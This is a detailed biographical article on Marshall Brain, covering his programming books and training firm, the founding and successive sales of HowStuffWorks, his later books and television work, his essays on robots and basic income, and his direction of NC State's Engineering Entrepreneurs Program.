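# Marshall Brain's career: programming teacher, founder of HowStuffWorks and director of engineering entrepreneurship at NC State

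## Education, teaching and programming books, 1961–1998

Marshall Brain (1961–2024) was an American engineer, teacher and writer who founded HowStuffWorks, a website that explains in plain language how things such as car engines and smoke detectors work. From 2012 until his death he directed the Engineering Entrepreneurs Program at North Carolina State University (NC State) in Raleigh. Engineering students in the program form teams that work like start-up companies. Crooks, in *Remembering Marshall Brain, Founder of HowStuffWorks*, credits his curiosity with educating "countless students, entrepreneurs and web surfers", and his colleagues at NC State also remembered his ability to explain almost anything to anyone.

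Brain taught computer programming for a living for about twelve years before he founded HowStuffWorks. He taught students at NC State and software developers at financial companies, and he wrote a series of technical manuals.

### Training and first teaching post

Brain was born in Santa Monica, California, on May 17, 1961. His father worked at McDonnell Douglas on the Apollo Moon missions. At home, Brain put together electronics kits, made a garage door opener from spare parts and built an amplifier with an enormous speaker for block parties. He told Smith (2022), the editor of the North Carolina news site WRAL TechWire, that his father's love of science had reached him "either by genetics or osmosis". The family later moved to Atlanta, where, according to Brack, his father helped engineer the MARTA transit system and Brain finished high school at Marist.

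Brain earned a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in Troy, New York, in 1983, and then a master's in computer science from NC State. *Marshall Brain II*, the profile on his NC State department's website, dates the master's to 1986, but the university's student newspaper, *Technician*, gave 1992 when it reported his death.

Circumstantial evidence suggests that Brain received his master's degree after 1986. According to NC State's *Remembering Marshall Brain*, Tom Miller, the professor who founded the Engineering Entrepreneurs Program, first met Brain in the late 1980s, when Brain was a master's student. Technician reported in a 2013 profile that Brain wrote his manual on Motif, a programming toolkit first released in 1989, while he was a graduate student. Either recollection could be imprecise, and neither points to 1992 in particular. Brain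 may have enrolled in 1986, the year he started teaching at NC State, but this is a guess, and the date of the degree remains uncertain.

The teaching dates are firmer. Brain wrote in his own biography that he taught in the computer science department from 1986 to 1992, and the university's obituary gives the same dates. He taught as a graduate assistant while he worked on his master's, and he told Technician in 2013 that he had "really loved" it. He also created *Emphasis on Teaching*, which the family's obituary on Dignity Memorial describes as a grassroots newsletter meant to improve how students learn. In 1992 the university named him to its Academy of Outstanding Teachers, which he still mentioned near the top of his personal website thirty years later.

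### *Motif Programming*

Motif, the subject of Brain's first book, was a toolkit for building windows, menus and buttons on computers that ran the Unix operating system. Unix users had traditionally worked by typing commands. The X Window System, or X, let a Unix machine draw windows and respond to a mouse, but it had no ready-made buttons or menus. With X alone, a programmer who wanted a button had to draw it and work out whether the user had clicked inside it. Motif supplied the buttons and menus. A Cardiff University course text treats Motif as one large component of X.

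A Motif programmer builds the screen from widgets, such as buttons, menus and text boxes. Each widget has resources, which are settings such as its label, color and width. To make a button do something, the programmer writes a function and attaches it to the button as a callback. The program then hands control to a loop inside the toolkit, which waits for the user to act and runs the matching callback. This last step was the hard part for people who had learned on older systems, where programs ran from top to bottom and stopped to ask for input when they needed it. In Motif the user decides what happens next, so the programmer has to prepare for events in any order.

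*Motif Programming* (Brain, 1992), published on February 21, 1992, is for readers with little or no experience of the subject. Its table of contents is a fair guide to how Brain taught. Straight after the introduction, he takes apart a complete Motif program. The next chapters introduce resources, callbacks, the manager widgets that arrange other widgets on the screen, menus and dialog boxes, one at a time. Brain then builds a tic-tac-toe game in one chapter and an application called mkill in the next (the name suggests a windowed version of "kill", the Unix command that stops a running program). The reader therefore has two finished applications a little past the halfway mark, before reaching the text widget or the less common parts of the toolkit.

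The chapters on Motif's internals, the X layer and drawing come last. Brain starts with what the reader can see on the screen and explains the underlying layers only when the reader has a use for them, whereas a reference manual would more naturally start with X, because everything else rests on it. The book still includes plenty of reference material. The library record for Digital Press' *Motif programming* (1992) lists 601 pages, with the bibliography on pages 347 to 349, and the roughly 250 pages after it are presumably appendixes and the index.

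Brain later wrote in an essay about his businesses that the major Wall Street firms decided to move from mainframes to Unix and Motif just as his 600-page beginners' book on Motif, a Unix toolkit, was coming out. Bank staff typically used mainframes, which are large central computers, through text-only terminals. Moving to Unix workstations meant rewriting the mainframe software with windows and menus, and most of the programmers who had to do it had never worked that way. A book like Brain's would normally find a small audience, but the firms needed someone to teach their programmers, and they started to call him.

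Brain attributed this to luck, since he had written the book without knowing Wall Street's plans. He is the only source for the story, and "all the major firms" is a sweeping claim. His later client list is broadly consistent with it. An author note on InformIT, a bookseller's website, describes his company as a specialist in training developers "at leading financial companies".

### Interface Technologies

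Brain started Interface Technologies in Raleigh in 1992 with a friend. By his account, they had the Motif book, $400 and the friend's PC, and knew nothing about starting a business. They offered training, consulting and programming. A business of this kind needs little money to start because it has almost nothing to buy. The customer pays for a course or for days of work, and the book served as both syllabus and advertisement.

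It grew to 20 or 25 employees and was, in Brain's words, "making several million dollars a year". He does not specify whether this was revenue or profit, but revenue is much more likely for a firm of that size.

How he left the software consultancy is less clear. Technician reported in 2013 that Brain "became a millionaire after selling his business", apparently referring to the consultancy. Brain mentions no sale and says his friend was still running the business after he had moved on to HowStuffWorks. Both accounts could be true if he sold his share to the friend, but neither mentions such a deal, a price or a date.

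The departure was probably gradual. The InformIT note that describes the firm's financial clients lists a Brain book published in 2000 among his recent titles. It still calls him "founder and principal" of Interface Technologies, two years after he began the website. Brain was right that the firm carried on. Its entry in the business directory Superpages gives 1992 as the founding year and Raleigh as the headquarters, and claims places on Deloitte & Touche's Fast 50, a list of fast-growing companies, in 1999, 2000 and 2001. By the time of that entry, the firm was also offering its services to lawyers.

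### The Prentice Hall books

After Motif, Brain began writing about Microsoft's software for a new publisher, Prentice Hall, producing one or two books a year. *Using Windows NT* appeared in 1993 and *Windows NT Administration* in 1994. Windows NT was Microsoft's operating system for business machines. Its main attraction for programmers was that each program ran in its own protected area of memory, so a crash in one did not normally bring down the others.

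*Win32 System Services* (1994) covered Windows programming at a lower level. Win32 is the set of functions a program calls to have Windows open a file, start a second task alongside the first, or send data over a network. Brain revised the book in 1996 and 2000, which suggests that it sold well.

In 1995 Brain published a book on the Microsoft Foundation Classes (MFC), and a new version followed in 1996. MFC is a C++ library that wraps Windows calls in ready-made components. It removed much of the repetitive code needed to write a Windows program directly in Win32 calls, because the programmer starts from a working window and adds the parts specific to the job. Brain also published *Windows Application Design with OLE 2.0* in 1995. OLE ("object linking and embedding") gave programmers a standard way to place one program's work inside another's document, such as a live spreadsheet in a letter.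 *Sybase System XI* (1996) covered a database system that many Wall Street firms used.

Brain's books and training business clearly helped each other. InformIT's *Marshall Brain* lists him as president of Interface Technologies alongside Lance Lovette, his co-author on MFC, who led software projects and taught beginner and advanced MFC classes. Teaching paying developers would soon have shown both men which explanations failed. The same note credits Brain with seven books on Windows NT, Sybase, Motif and MFC, which matches the number of separate technical titles he had published by 1996 if the two versions of the MFC book count as one.

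### BYG Publishing and *The Teenager's Guide to the Real World*

Brain had trouble finding a publisher for his eighth book, which was for teenagers. He was still a little sore about this years later, and wrote that publishers "STILL snub you" however many successful books you have behind you. His previous seven books were programming manuals, which were weak evidence that he could write for teenagers. He and his wife set up a small press in Raleigh, BYG Publishing, and published *The Teenager's Guide to the Real World* in 1997 as a 348-page paperback.

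The premise, according to the book's website, BYG Publishing's *The Teenager's Guide to the Real World*, is that teenagers get to design their own lives but do not know the rules. Most people take decades to learn the rules by trial and error, and Brain meant to shorten the process by writing them down. He took up questions that a teenager might ask, such as why society has so many laws, why adults worry so much about money and why the world seems so unfair. CELA's *The teenager's guide to the real world* (1997), a library catalog entry for the audio edition, lists blunt answers such as "money really matters" and "adults rule the world", along with advice to find an enjoyable career and an explanation of why peer pressure fades after high school. The approach is similar to that of the programming books, in that Brain treats adult life as a system that looks arbitrary until somebody explains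 the parts.

The New York Public Library put the Guide on its 1999 list of Books for the Teen Age, which is the best independent evidence of its quality. Most of the other praise comes from *What People Are Saying about "The Teenager's Guide to the Real World"!*, a selection of quotations chosen by the Brains' own company, BYG Publishing. In it, *Nurturing Magazine* praised the book's "old-fashioned morals", which children hear from their parents and ignore. Jeff Newcamp, a teenage reviewer, thought Brain had handled abortion and premarital sex tastefully, and wrote that the book "certainly defined the adult world to me".

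The book's first printing was 5,000 copies. Brain counted eight printings when he wrote about the book in the 2000s, and NC State later counted ten. He did not give the size of the later printings, so total sales are unknown.

Brain used the press as an example of how a small business makes money, using round numbers for an imaginary paperback. Printing costs about $2 a copy for a run of 1,000 or more, and the cover price is $15 or $20. At $20, 1,000 copies cost $2,000 to print and sell for $20,000. Selling 10,000 copies would bring in $200,000, and selling 100,000 would bring in $2 million.

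These figures are gross, as Brain himself said. The bookseller and the warehouse still have to be paid. If the bookseller takes half the cover price, a common rate in the trade, the $20,000 falls to $10,000 before storage, shipping and printing. The $20,000 also depends on selling every copy, and it doesn't account for the months the author spent writing. At Brain's figure of $2 a copy, the Guide's actual first printing would have cost about $10,000. That was a real risk for a couple with an untested book, though a modest one compared with what most businesses need to start.

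BYG also gave away a good deal of material. *BYG Publishing Offers the Following Free Resources* (1997) links to the full text of 20 chapters of the Guide, and to pages on personal finance, household dangers to children, the qualities of good teachers (under the old newsletter's name, *Emphasis on Teaching*) and how to build a cheap bluebird house. It also links to How Stuff Works, for anyone who had wondered how a car engine works or what makes a refrigerator cold.

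## HowStuffWorks from hobby to $250 million sale, 1998–2014

Brain started HowStuffWorks as a hobby in July 1998 and wrote the first articles at his kitchen table. (A BYG Publishing page dated 1997 links to the site, but the link was presumably added later.) He had finished his eighth book and wanted to try the World Wide Web. He told Smith he liked being able to release each article as soon as he finished it, whereas with a book he had to write the whole thing first.

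Brain wrote HowStuffWorks for readers like his teenage self. At that age he liked to take things apart and read magazines about it, but much of what he read was "over my head", as he put it in Writers Write's *Online Magazine Probes How Stuff Works* (2000). His father had died when he was 15, and after that he had nobody to explain things to him. He wanted people to be able to learn from the site without feeling lost. WRAL's *Have a Question?*, an early report by a local television station, traces the idea for the site to Brain's *The Teenager's Guide to the Real World*, which is plausible because he had readers of about the same age in mind for both.

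Brain said in a podcast interview quoted by Crooks that no one cared about HowStuffWorks until he had published about 20 articles. He told Smith that he tried to post one a week and that the site went unnoticed for about half a year. The numbers roughly agree. Twenty weekly articles starting in July 1998 would have run to late November, and the San Fernando Valley Business Journal reported that Hitbox, a tracking service, counted 94,000 visitors that December. Brain said the site's growth began when somebody with a large following found his article on water towers and liked it.

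According to the same newspaper, CoolSiteOfTheDay.com gave HowStuffWorks its "Coolest Site on the Internet" award in January 1999, and Brain began to suspect he had something bigger than a hobby. He later recalled receiving the award at a big ceremony in New York about two years after he started, and said it was the reason the site became a company. The newspaper's dates are probably more accurate, because they were published in late 2000 and place the incorporation in September 1999, little more than a year after the site's first article. Brain may have confused two awards.

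### How Brain explained a car engine

"How Car Engines Work" is usually named as the first article. Strickland (2017), in *The HowStuffWorks Story Part One*, admitted that the staff had never got a clear account of this, but Brain repeatedly said it was the first. A blog copy, *Engine* (2006), dates from eight years later, so its text may include revisions. Brain drew the original pictures, which he told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution were "eventually expunged".

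Brain begins the explanation with a potato cannon. Lighting a tiny amount of gasoline in a small, closed space produces expanding gas that can throw a potato 500 feet. He then asks the reader to imagine repeating the explosion hundreds of times a minute and putting the energy to better use. That, he writes, is the core of a car engine. He then introduces the four-stroke combustion cycle, which nearly all cars use to repeat the explosion.

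The strokes are movements of a piston, a metal plug that slides up and down inside a cylinder. The piston moves down and draws in air and gasoline, then moves up and compresses the mixture. A spark lights the mixture, and the burning gas drives the piston down again. The next upward stroke pushes out the burnt gas, and the cycle starts over. The potato cannon example makes this sequence easier to understand, so the reader doesn't have to memorize it. A cannon has to be reloaded after every shot, and three of the four strokes reload the cylinder.

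The comparison leaves out compression, which is a large part of how an engine gets useful work from a small amount of gasoline. A simple potato cannon burns its fuel without compressing it first, so the reader has to learn about compression separately. Still, Brain starts from something the reader can picture, as he did in *Motif Programming*.

He applied it to a wide range of subjects. The articles listed in his HowStuffWorks biography cover smoke detectors, oscillating sprinklers, cruise missiles, bread as a technology, the cost of building the Great Pyramid today and whether a penny dropped from the Empire State Building could kill someone. He found help with subjects he knew less well. At the time of the WRAL report, he was working with a lawyer on the legal system, a brain surgeon on the brain and a woman in China on the abacus. *So That's How That Works*, by the librarian Brooks (2002),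 describes an alphabetical list of "Supercategories!" down the left side of each page, from which readers could browse.

The approach suits some subjects better than others. Some years after Brain had stopped running the site, Gary Stern reviewed it in Link-Up Digital's *Figuring Out How Stuff Works*. He enjoyed Brain's article on asphalt, which starts from crude oil, but found the one on evolution superficial and wanted experts to be more involved in the writing. An engine has a limited number of parts, each with a job to do, so a short article can cover it fairly completely, which is much harder to do with evolution.

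### Venture capital and layoffs, 1999–2001

By February 2000 the site had more than 650,000 visitors a month, about seven times the figure for December 1998. It also had investors. The fullest account of the company's finances is Genesis Capital's *The Convex Group Acquires HowStuffWorks Inc*, an advisory firm's repost of a *Triangle Business Journal* story from September 2002. According to that story, Southeast Interactive Technology Funds, a venture capital firm in Durham, led a $5.1 million round that officially launched the company in January 2000. (Venture capital is money invested in a young company in return for a share of its ownership.)

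The San Fernando Valley Business Journal reported different figures, $900,000 in January 2000 and $4.5 million in May. The total is $5.4 million, so the two newspapers were probably describing much the same money. The company was then looking for another $2 million or $3 million, and in June 2001 it filed plans to raise $2 million through a private stock offering. Selling all of that stock would have brought the total to a little over $7 million, but neither newspaper reported whether investors bought it.

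"We were blessed by not receiving a lot of venture capital," Brain told the San Fernando Valley paper. He argued that investors expect a company to spend what they give it, and that two people with an idea can spend $100 million only by hiring 1,000 people and buying a lot of advertising.

The company put much of its effort into distributing its articles. It supplied them to the *USA Today* website, a new technology section in the *Los Angeles Times* and, through a syndication agreement, about 600 other newspapers and magazines. Allison Walsh, who arranged the *Los Angeles Times* deal, said the company was doing it for the 1.1 million daily readers and not "for revenue right now". The company also had its own children's magazine. When a Russian submarine sank in 2000, the site had an article on how submarines work, and on the morning after that year's presidential election it needed one on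 the Electoral College.

She and Brain were reluctant to discuss revenue in detail. Brain would say only that the company needed about $2 million to break even.

The plan depended on advertising, but Brain did not get as much as he had hoped, as the dot-com crash was putting many of the companies that bought ads on websites out of business. Meanwhile, the staff had grown to as many as 38, and the company had moved from NC State's Centennial Campus to larger offices in Cary. If each employee cost $70,000 a year in pay and overheads (a guess), 38 people would have cost about $2.7 million a year, and $5 million would have lasted less than two years without other income.

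The management changed several times in this period. Brain stepped down as chief executive and became chairman and head content developer. Marco Fregenal, the co-founder and president, ran the company for a few months and left early in 2001. Around September 2001, the company laid off nearly half of its roughly 30 employees. Dean Jordan, a former president of the Carolina Hurricanes ice hockey team, took over soon afterwards. People close to the later sale told the *Triangle Business Journal* that his job was to make the company more attractive to buyers.

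### The sale to the Convex Group, 2002

The buyer was the Convex Group, an Atlanta investment company founded by Jeff Arnold, who also founded the medical website WebMD. One of Arnold's colleagues there, Thomas Tull, had left HowStuffWorks' early investor, Southeast Interactive, the year before. The newspaper did not report whether Tull brought the two sides together.

Convex paid a little more than $1 million, according to the newspaper's unnamed sources. The original investors also got a promissory note, a written promise to pay, which they could cash only if Convex sold HowStuffWorks to someone else. An arrangement like this lets a buyer take over a struggling company for little money up front, while the sellers keep some chance of a better price later.

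It is unclear who got the $1 million. The newspaper also wrote that the original owners "get their money only when The Convex Group sells off HowStuffWorks", which suggests that they may have received little or no cash in 2002. It did not report the size of the note. Even if the investors had received all the cash, they would have recovered only about a fifth of the $5.1 million round.

Accounts differ on the price and the date. Strickland also gives $1 million, but The Atlanta Journal-Constitution put the price at $2 million. The higher figure might include the note, though this is speculation. Discovery Communications' 2007 announcement, its company biography *Jeff Arnold* and Next TV's *Discovery To Buy HowStuffWorks* all date Convex's ownership from 2003, but they appeared at least four years after the sale. The *Triangle Business Journal* reported in September 2002 that the sale had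 happened roughly six months earlier, so Convex must have bought the company by that September, most likely in March.

### Growth under Convex

Convex openly planned to resell HowStuffWorks at a profit. Arnold had spent hundreds of millions of dollars building the WebMD brand, but he decided to market HowStuffWorks without advertising. He hired a team in Chicago to study what people typed into search engines and get the site's articles into the top three Google results for thousands of searches. Monthly visitors rose from 2 million in 2002 to 11 million by September 2007.

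Brain's early articles probably helped a good deal, because they had been collecting links since 1998 and search engines rank a page partly by how many other sites link to it. Brain said there were "a zillion links" into the site and called them a legacy it would have forever. An explanation of a car engine also stays useful much longer than a news story.

New writing seems to have played a smaller part, at least toward the end. When Strickland joined in February 2007, he was one of two full-time staff writers, and the front page carried one new article a week. The company had meanwhile acquired digital rights to more than 30,000 books and 800,000 images. In April, HowStuffWorks (2007) announced a $75 million funding round "for growth and refinancing purposes". The company began hiring writers again after that, a few months after Strickland joined.

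### Discovery and Blucora, 2007–2014

Discovery Communications, the owner of the Discovery Channel, announced on October 15, 2007, that it would buy HowStuffWorks but did not disclose the price. Executives familiar with the deal told Next TV that the price was about $250 million in cash, and Karnitschnig (2007) reported the same figure in *The Wall Street Journal*. He added that HowStuffWorks was not yet profitable and that its owners included the investor Carl Icahn.

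The $250 million bought more than a website. Discovery also got:

- ConsumerGuide.com, which published product ratings and reviews
- a database of digital maps owned by GeoNova Group, formerly MapQuest Publishing
- QuickCompliance, a medical education business
- a minority stake in HSW International, a separate public company with rights to the HowStuffWorks name and articles in Brazil and China

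Between 2002 and the $250 million sale to Discovery, investors put at least $75 million into the company, and it grew much larger, reaching 160 employees. The increase from the $1 million of 2002 therefore doesn't mean that Convex multiplied its money 250 times.

Discovery had more than 100,000 hours of television and wanted somewhere to put it online. It planned to cut the programs into short clips and place them beside relevant articles, so that a reader looking up telescopes, for example, could also watch one in use. It also launched a television series under the site's name in November 2008.

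At the time of the sale, Brain was still contributing from his home in North Carolina, though WRAL TechWire noted that other people now owned the company. He described himself as its "media personality" and had represented it on programs including *The Oprah Winfrey Show*. He welcomed the deal, and under Discovery he started a short podcast called *BrainStuff*.

In April 2014 Discovery agreed to sell HowStuffWorks to Blucora, the owner of the search company InfoSpace, for $45 million. CBS News' *Discovery takes big loss on HowStuffWorks sale* compared this with the $250 million paid in 2007, a fall of 82 percent. The loss on the site was probably smaller, because the 2007 price also covered the other businesses. Strickland, who was still on the staff, found the low price hard to take. He recalled that Discovery was selling or closing several of its online businesses at the time.

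Blucora sold InfoSpace and HowStuffWorks together in 2016, again for $45 million, to OpenMail, which later renamed itself System1. System1 still lists the site among its own (System1, *HowStuffWorks*). The podcast business became a separate company in 2017 with a $15 million investment (HowStuffWorks, 2017), and the radio company iHeartMedia bought it in 2018.

### What Brain earned from the sales

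Convex had owned HowStuffWorks for five years when Discovery bought it for $250 million, but many profiles state that Brain was the seller. Stern made this mistake in his review, as did Cobb (2011) in his written introduction to a podcast episode with Brain. Brain (2020) accurately wrote on his website that he started HowStuffWorks as a hobby and that Discovery "purchased HowStuffWorks.com for $250 million", but he did not name the seller, so a reader could easily assume it was him.

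Brain's actual earnings are unknown. Venture investors often have the right to get their money back before a founder receives anything. If Southeast Interactive and the other investors had such terms, a sale for about $1 million in 2002 would have left Brain with nothing for his shares.

The Discovery deal was the kind of resale that should have let the promissory note's holders collect. But the newspaper called the holders both "original investors" and "original owners", and only the second phrase clearly includes Brain. He could also have received shares from Convex for his continuing work. No known source shows whether he received anything in 2007, or how much.

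## Books, television and public speaking, 2001–2020

After he gave up running HowStuffWorks, Brain wrote about engineering, parenting, business, robots and religion, and hosted television programs about factories. Trade publishers published his popular science books and his book on religion. Most of his other books came from BYG Publishing, the press he ran with his wife, which published eight of his titles between 2012 and 2015.

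Brain had put several of the BYG books on his website for free before they came out as books, so their publication dates can be misleading. *Manna*, for example, came out as a book in 2012 but had been online since 2003. Some lists of his books also include a 2006 contract law review for students, which is probably by another author named Brain.

### Popular science and engineering

Wiley published *Marshall Brain's How Stuff Works* in 2001, and *More How Stuff Works* and *What If...?* followed in 2002. *What If...?* answers odd questions, as the website had done with one about a penny dropped from the Empire State Building.

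*The Engineering Book* (2015) covers 250 milestones, from the catapult to Curiosity, the NASA rover that landed on Mars in 2012. Brain discussed the book in *The Marvels of Engineering*, an interview for young professionals published by the oil industry magazine JPT. He said the most impressive engineering may be the kind that works so well people stop noticing it, such as sewers, fresh water and the power grid.

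Brain's account of the Alaska pipeline shows how he explained a large project. He sets out the difficulties first, so that the design makes sense. The oil is in a harsh, remote place, and ships, trains and trucks often cannot move enough of it, so it needs a pipeline. The pipe has to carry warm oil across tundra without thawing the ground or letting the oil freeze, cross a major fault line, and run reliably for decades. He had explained the car engine in a similar way.

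He was also interested in failures. The engineers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State made it slim and light, partly for looks and partly to save money. They did not yet understand aeroelastic flutter, which Brain compared to a tight rope vibrating in the wind. The comparison leaves out why the movement became so violent. As the deck twisted, it drew more energy from the wind, which made it twist further. The bridge collapsed, and engineers revised their practices.

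Brain thought the public rarely noticed engineers, although there were about 2 million of them in the United States. He singled out John W. Bowser, who was in charge of building the Empire State Building. Bowser's 3,400 workers finished its 102 stories in a year and 45 days. Brain also told JPT that in 30 years, robots or 3D printers would build a cathedral in a week.

*The Doomsday Book*, published on October 6, 2020, is about the science behind the greatest threats to humanity. Brain had already discussed how much people depend on engineering in 2013, when he told *Technician* that if the gasoline supply stopped, "we would all starve to death" because nothing would move the food. Brain's website lists other late projects, including articles on climate change for WRAL TechWire and a free online thought experiment about Elon Musk's proposed Mars colony of a million people.

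He wrote about smaller dangers in *50 Things That Can Kill Your Child and How to Avoid All of Them* (2013). Crooks gives two examples from the book, an extra-strength Tylenol and a cigarette butt off the sidewalk. BYG's early website already had a page on household dangers to children.

### Television and public speaking

Brain hosted two programs on the National Geographic Channel in 2008 and 2009, *Who Knew? with Marshall Brain* and *Factory Floor with Marshall Brain*. Both covered how companies design and manufacture ordinary products, including tennis balls and beer. For a while, the rival Discovery Channel also had *How Stuff Works*, a series tied to his website.

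Brain visited more than 40 factories for *Factory Floor*, which ran for one season. "Factories are just cool," he told Technician, and he called them some of the most interesting systems people have made. They also suited television because a viewer can follow a tennis ball from one machine to the next and see what each does, whereas the inside of a running car engine is hard to film.

Brain was also a frequent guest on other people's programs, including *The Oprah Winfrey Show*, *Good Morning America*, *The Dr. Oz Show* and *Modern Marvels*, a History Channel series about technology. CNN interviewed him on August 15, 2003, the day after a blackout hit much of the northeastern United States. He recorded hundreds of short radio pieces for the Cox network.

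Brain turned this experience into a business. In *Consulting, Speaking, Coaching and Interviews with Marshall Brain*, he offered speeches, executive coaching, help with software projects and scientific fact-checking for film and television scripts. He told potential clients that he had written thousands of pieces for HowStuffWorks. Even 2,000 pieces between 1998 and the 2007 sale would be about four a week, so the figure presumably includes many short items.

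Brain spoke at a manufacturing forum at NC State on March 25, 2013. He told Technician beforehand that automation was bringing factories back to North Carolina, arguing that machines had made labor such a small part of a product's cost that companies had to reconsider whether they needed to go overseas. He also told students that the field had many jobs, with starting salaries of $60,000 to $80,000. In his essays on robots he was less optimistic and expected nearly every manufacturing job to disappear. He could have held both views, since a factory with few workers still needs engineers for the time being.

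### Business advice

*How to Make a Million Dollars* apparently began as a talk at Duke University. It became one of the most popular articles on Brain's website, and BYG published it as a book in 2012. A companion book from the same year explains how to raise money from venture capitalists and from angel investors, who put their own money into young companies. Brain was himself an angel investor with Triangle Angel Partners, a Raleigh-area group.

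Brain's main argument was that starting a business is easier than most people think. In the essay about his three businesses, he wrote that he was "no genius" and that if he could do it, anyone could. He pointed to simple websites with large audiences, such as the Drudge Report and Slashdot, and to Google's AdSense program, which pays site owners to carry advertisements. He admitted that luck had helped him, but argued that he could not have been lucky with HowStuffWorks if he had never written it.

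Some time after his return to NC State in 2012, Brain spoke to about 100 students at the university's International Business Club. According to Technician, he told them that anyone could use online resources to publish a book, build a website or learn to make phone apps. His own first success, he said, came from notes he had written to help students, which became popular and won him a book contract. The book was presumably *Motif Programming*. (The newspaper also has him selling HowStuffWorks for $1 million "last year", when the sale was about a decade old.)

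Brain then told the students that "99.95 percent of you won't do anything with" his advice. He seems to have meant this as a provocation, and he concluded that because so few people try, those who do have a good chance.

That conclusion is doubtful, because a new business has to compete with existing businesses, whatever the founder's classmates do. Brain had also argued nearly the opposite in his 2003 essay *Robots in 2015*, where he wrote that people who lost their jobs to robots could not rely on starting companies. He cited the author Robert Kiyosaki's claim that nine out of ten companies fail within five years and nine out of ten of the survivors fail later, which leaves a 1 percent chance of lasting success.

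The advice is sounder for the cheap projects he recommended. A student can fail at several websites without losing much money, and even a book that sells badly has some value. Brain told JPT's readers to write a book about a topic in their field, because they would become experts along the way and have something to talk about in job interviews. He had done this himself in graduate school and said the book gave him an advantage in the marketplace.

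### Robots, jobs and a guaranteed income

Brain opened *Robotic Nation*, the first of his 2003 essays on automation, with an ordering kiosk at his local McDonald's, and predicted that more than half the American workforce would be unemployed by 2055 because of robots. He assumed that computers would improve about a thousandfold every 20 years, so that a $1,000 machine would match the processing power of a human brain by around 2040. Once robots could also see well, he expected them to take nearly all the jobs in construction (6 million), manufacturing (16 million), transportation (3 million) and hotels and restaurants (10 million), plus at least 15 million in wholesale and retail. Together these made up at least 50 million of the 114 million employees in the 2000 census, or 44 percent. He expected the first wave to reach fast food around 2030, when a $10,000 robot could replace three part-time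 workers and pay for itself in four months. He also thought airlines might start replacing pilots as early as 2015. Airlines still used pilots when he wrote *The Second Intelligent Species* (2015), in which he expected truck drivers to be replaced first. He also predicted there that conscious machines would probably appear around 2040, and that their successors would come to see humans much as humans see cockroaches.

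*Manna* presents the forecast as a story with two endings. In its first chapter, a burger chain in Cary installs software that directs workers through headsets, one small step at a time, even telling them to block open a restroom door. Performance nearly doubles, and the chain cuts more than 3,000 jobs, mostly those of managers and assistant managers, while the burger flippers stay for the moment. Robots later take most of the remaining jobs, and the government moves the unemployed into windowless brown dormitories, where polite robots turn back anyone who walks too far. The narrator gets out because his father once bought him shares in the Australia Project, a society in which everyone receives 1,000 credits a week to spend on what the robots make, without having to work. Brain clearly preferred Australia, but its residents have no anonymity, and the system logs even a walk to the park.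 America is also full of cameras, so the main difference between the two societies is who owns the robots. BYUradio's *Chasing Curiosity and How Stuff Works* (2018) still billed Brain as the story's author fifteen years later.

In *Robotic Freedom*, Brain proposed paying every American citizen $25,000 a year from a central account. He listed 16 ways to fill it, from taxes on very high incomes to advertisements on the backs of banknotes, which he estimated would raise about $25 a person. His best precedent was Alaska's oil fund, which paid each resident about $1,500 in 2002. Paying the full stipend to nearly 300 million people would have cost about $7.5 trillion a year, three-quarters of the $10 trillion American economy. Brain replied to this objection in his *Robotic Nation FAQ* that payments would start at $500 and rise over one to two decades, and that the extra spending would help the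 economy double in size. He assumed this growth without demonstrating it. He returned to the subject in *Basic Income* (2014) and in his 2015 book, which suggested "virtual jobs". A company that automated a job would keep it on the books and pay the wages into the fund. This would in effect tax automation, and at full wages it would remove much of the saving that was supposed to make companies buy robots quickly.

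### Religion and the meaning of life

Brain, an atheist, asked on his free website *Why Won't God Heal Amputees?* whether God is real and whether prayer works. Many Christians believe that God heals sick people in answer to prayer, and in the Gospels Jesus promises his followers that they will receive what they ask for. When a cancer disappears after prayer, it is hard to tell why, because the patient has usually had treatment as well and some cancers shrink for no known reason.

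A missing leg is a much clearer test. Human legs do not grow back, so nobody could attribute a regrown leg to medicine or luck. Brain argued that this never happens, however many people pray for it. He concluded that God is imaginary and that the apparent healings have ordinary causes.

A common Christian reply is that God may refuse a request for reasons people cannot understand. Some add that in the Gospel of Luke, Jesus heals a servant whose ear has just been cut off. The first reply protects belief in God from the amputee argument, but it also makes healings weaker evidence, since believers can then explain any outcome. The argument works best against people who cite recoveries as proof that prayer works, and has much less force against believers who do not expect miracles.

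Brain followed the site with a book, *How "God" Works* (2015). Some lists show the book twice, with different subtitles but the same ISBN. Crooks reports that Brain was pleased with the number of online debates the website had started.

He also gave TED talks on global warming and the meaning of life. In the second, he proposed that humans should "create heaven on earth", by which he meant luxurious housing, food, water, health care, education and safety for everyone, without wrecking the planet. In *The Second Intelligent Species*, he used the same phrase for the world he hoped a basic income would lead to, where robots would do the work.

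## Directing the Engineering Entrepreneurs Program, 2012–2024

In 2012, twenty years after he stopped teaching programming at NC State, Brain returned to direct its Engineering Entrepreneurs Program (EEP). The university named him a Distinguished Engineering Alumnus the same year. The program was already 19 years old, and many of the achievements NC State cites for it predate his arrival.

### The program Brain took over

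Tom Miller joined NC State's electrical and computer engineering faculty in 1982 and began informally mentoring students who wanted to start technology companies. According to NC State's *Welcoming Tom Miller Back to the Entrepreneurship Pack*, he and a few colleagues won a National Science Foundation grant in 1993 to make this part of the curriculum. The money came through SUCCEED, a coalition of southeastern engineering schools that wanted fewer students to drop out of engineering, so one aim was to give freshmen and sophomores real design work before they lost interest.

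*The Engineering Entrepreneurs Program at NC State University* (Miller, Walsh and Brickley, 2002) described how the program worked. Seniors played the founders of a high-tech company whose product was their required senior design project. Younger students joined for one credit as "ground floor employees" and did jobs such as product testing and market surveys. One early team, Body Systems Innovations, built a prototype that counted a swimmer's strokes and reported lap times during the swim. Every week the students heard a speaker, such as a venture capitalist, a lawyer or the founder of a failed company.

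There were no exams. Each team presented its plans, its progress and finally its prototype, and students' grades depended on how well they had filled the roles agreed at the start. The seniors and the younger students also assessed each other, and these assessments could move a final grade by a whole letter.

NC State's *Engineering Entrepreneurs Program (EEP)* lists three courses today. ECE 383 is a one-credit introduction to entrepreneurship and product development for juniors and seniors. ECE 482 and ECE 483 are three-credit courses that together make up a senior design project. In ECE 482, students decide what to make, find out whether anyone wants it and produce a high-level design. In ECE 483, they build a working prototype, plan how the company would operate and cover its costs, and prepare material for investors.

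Most of the seniors arrive without an idea for a product, according to *Entrepreneurship for Engineers at North Carolina State University* (2025), a conference abstract about the course. They spend the fall interviewing possible customers and studying competitors, with help from three instructors and a volunteer mentor from a global engineering firm. Most later take jobs at established engineering companies.

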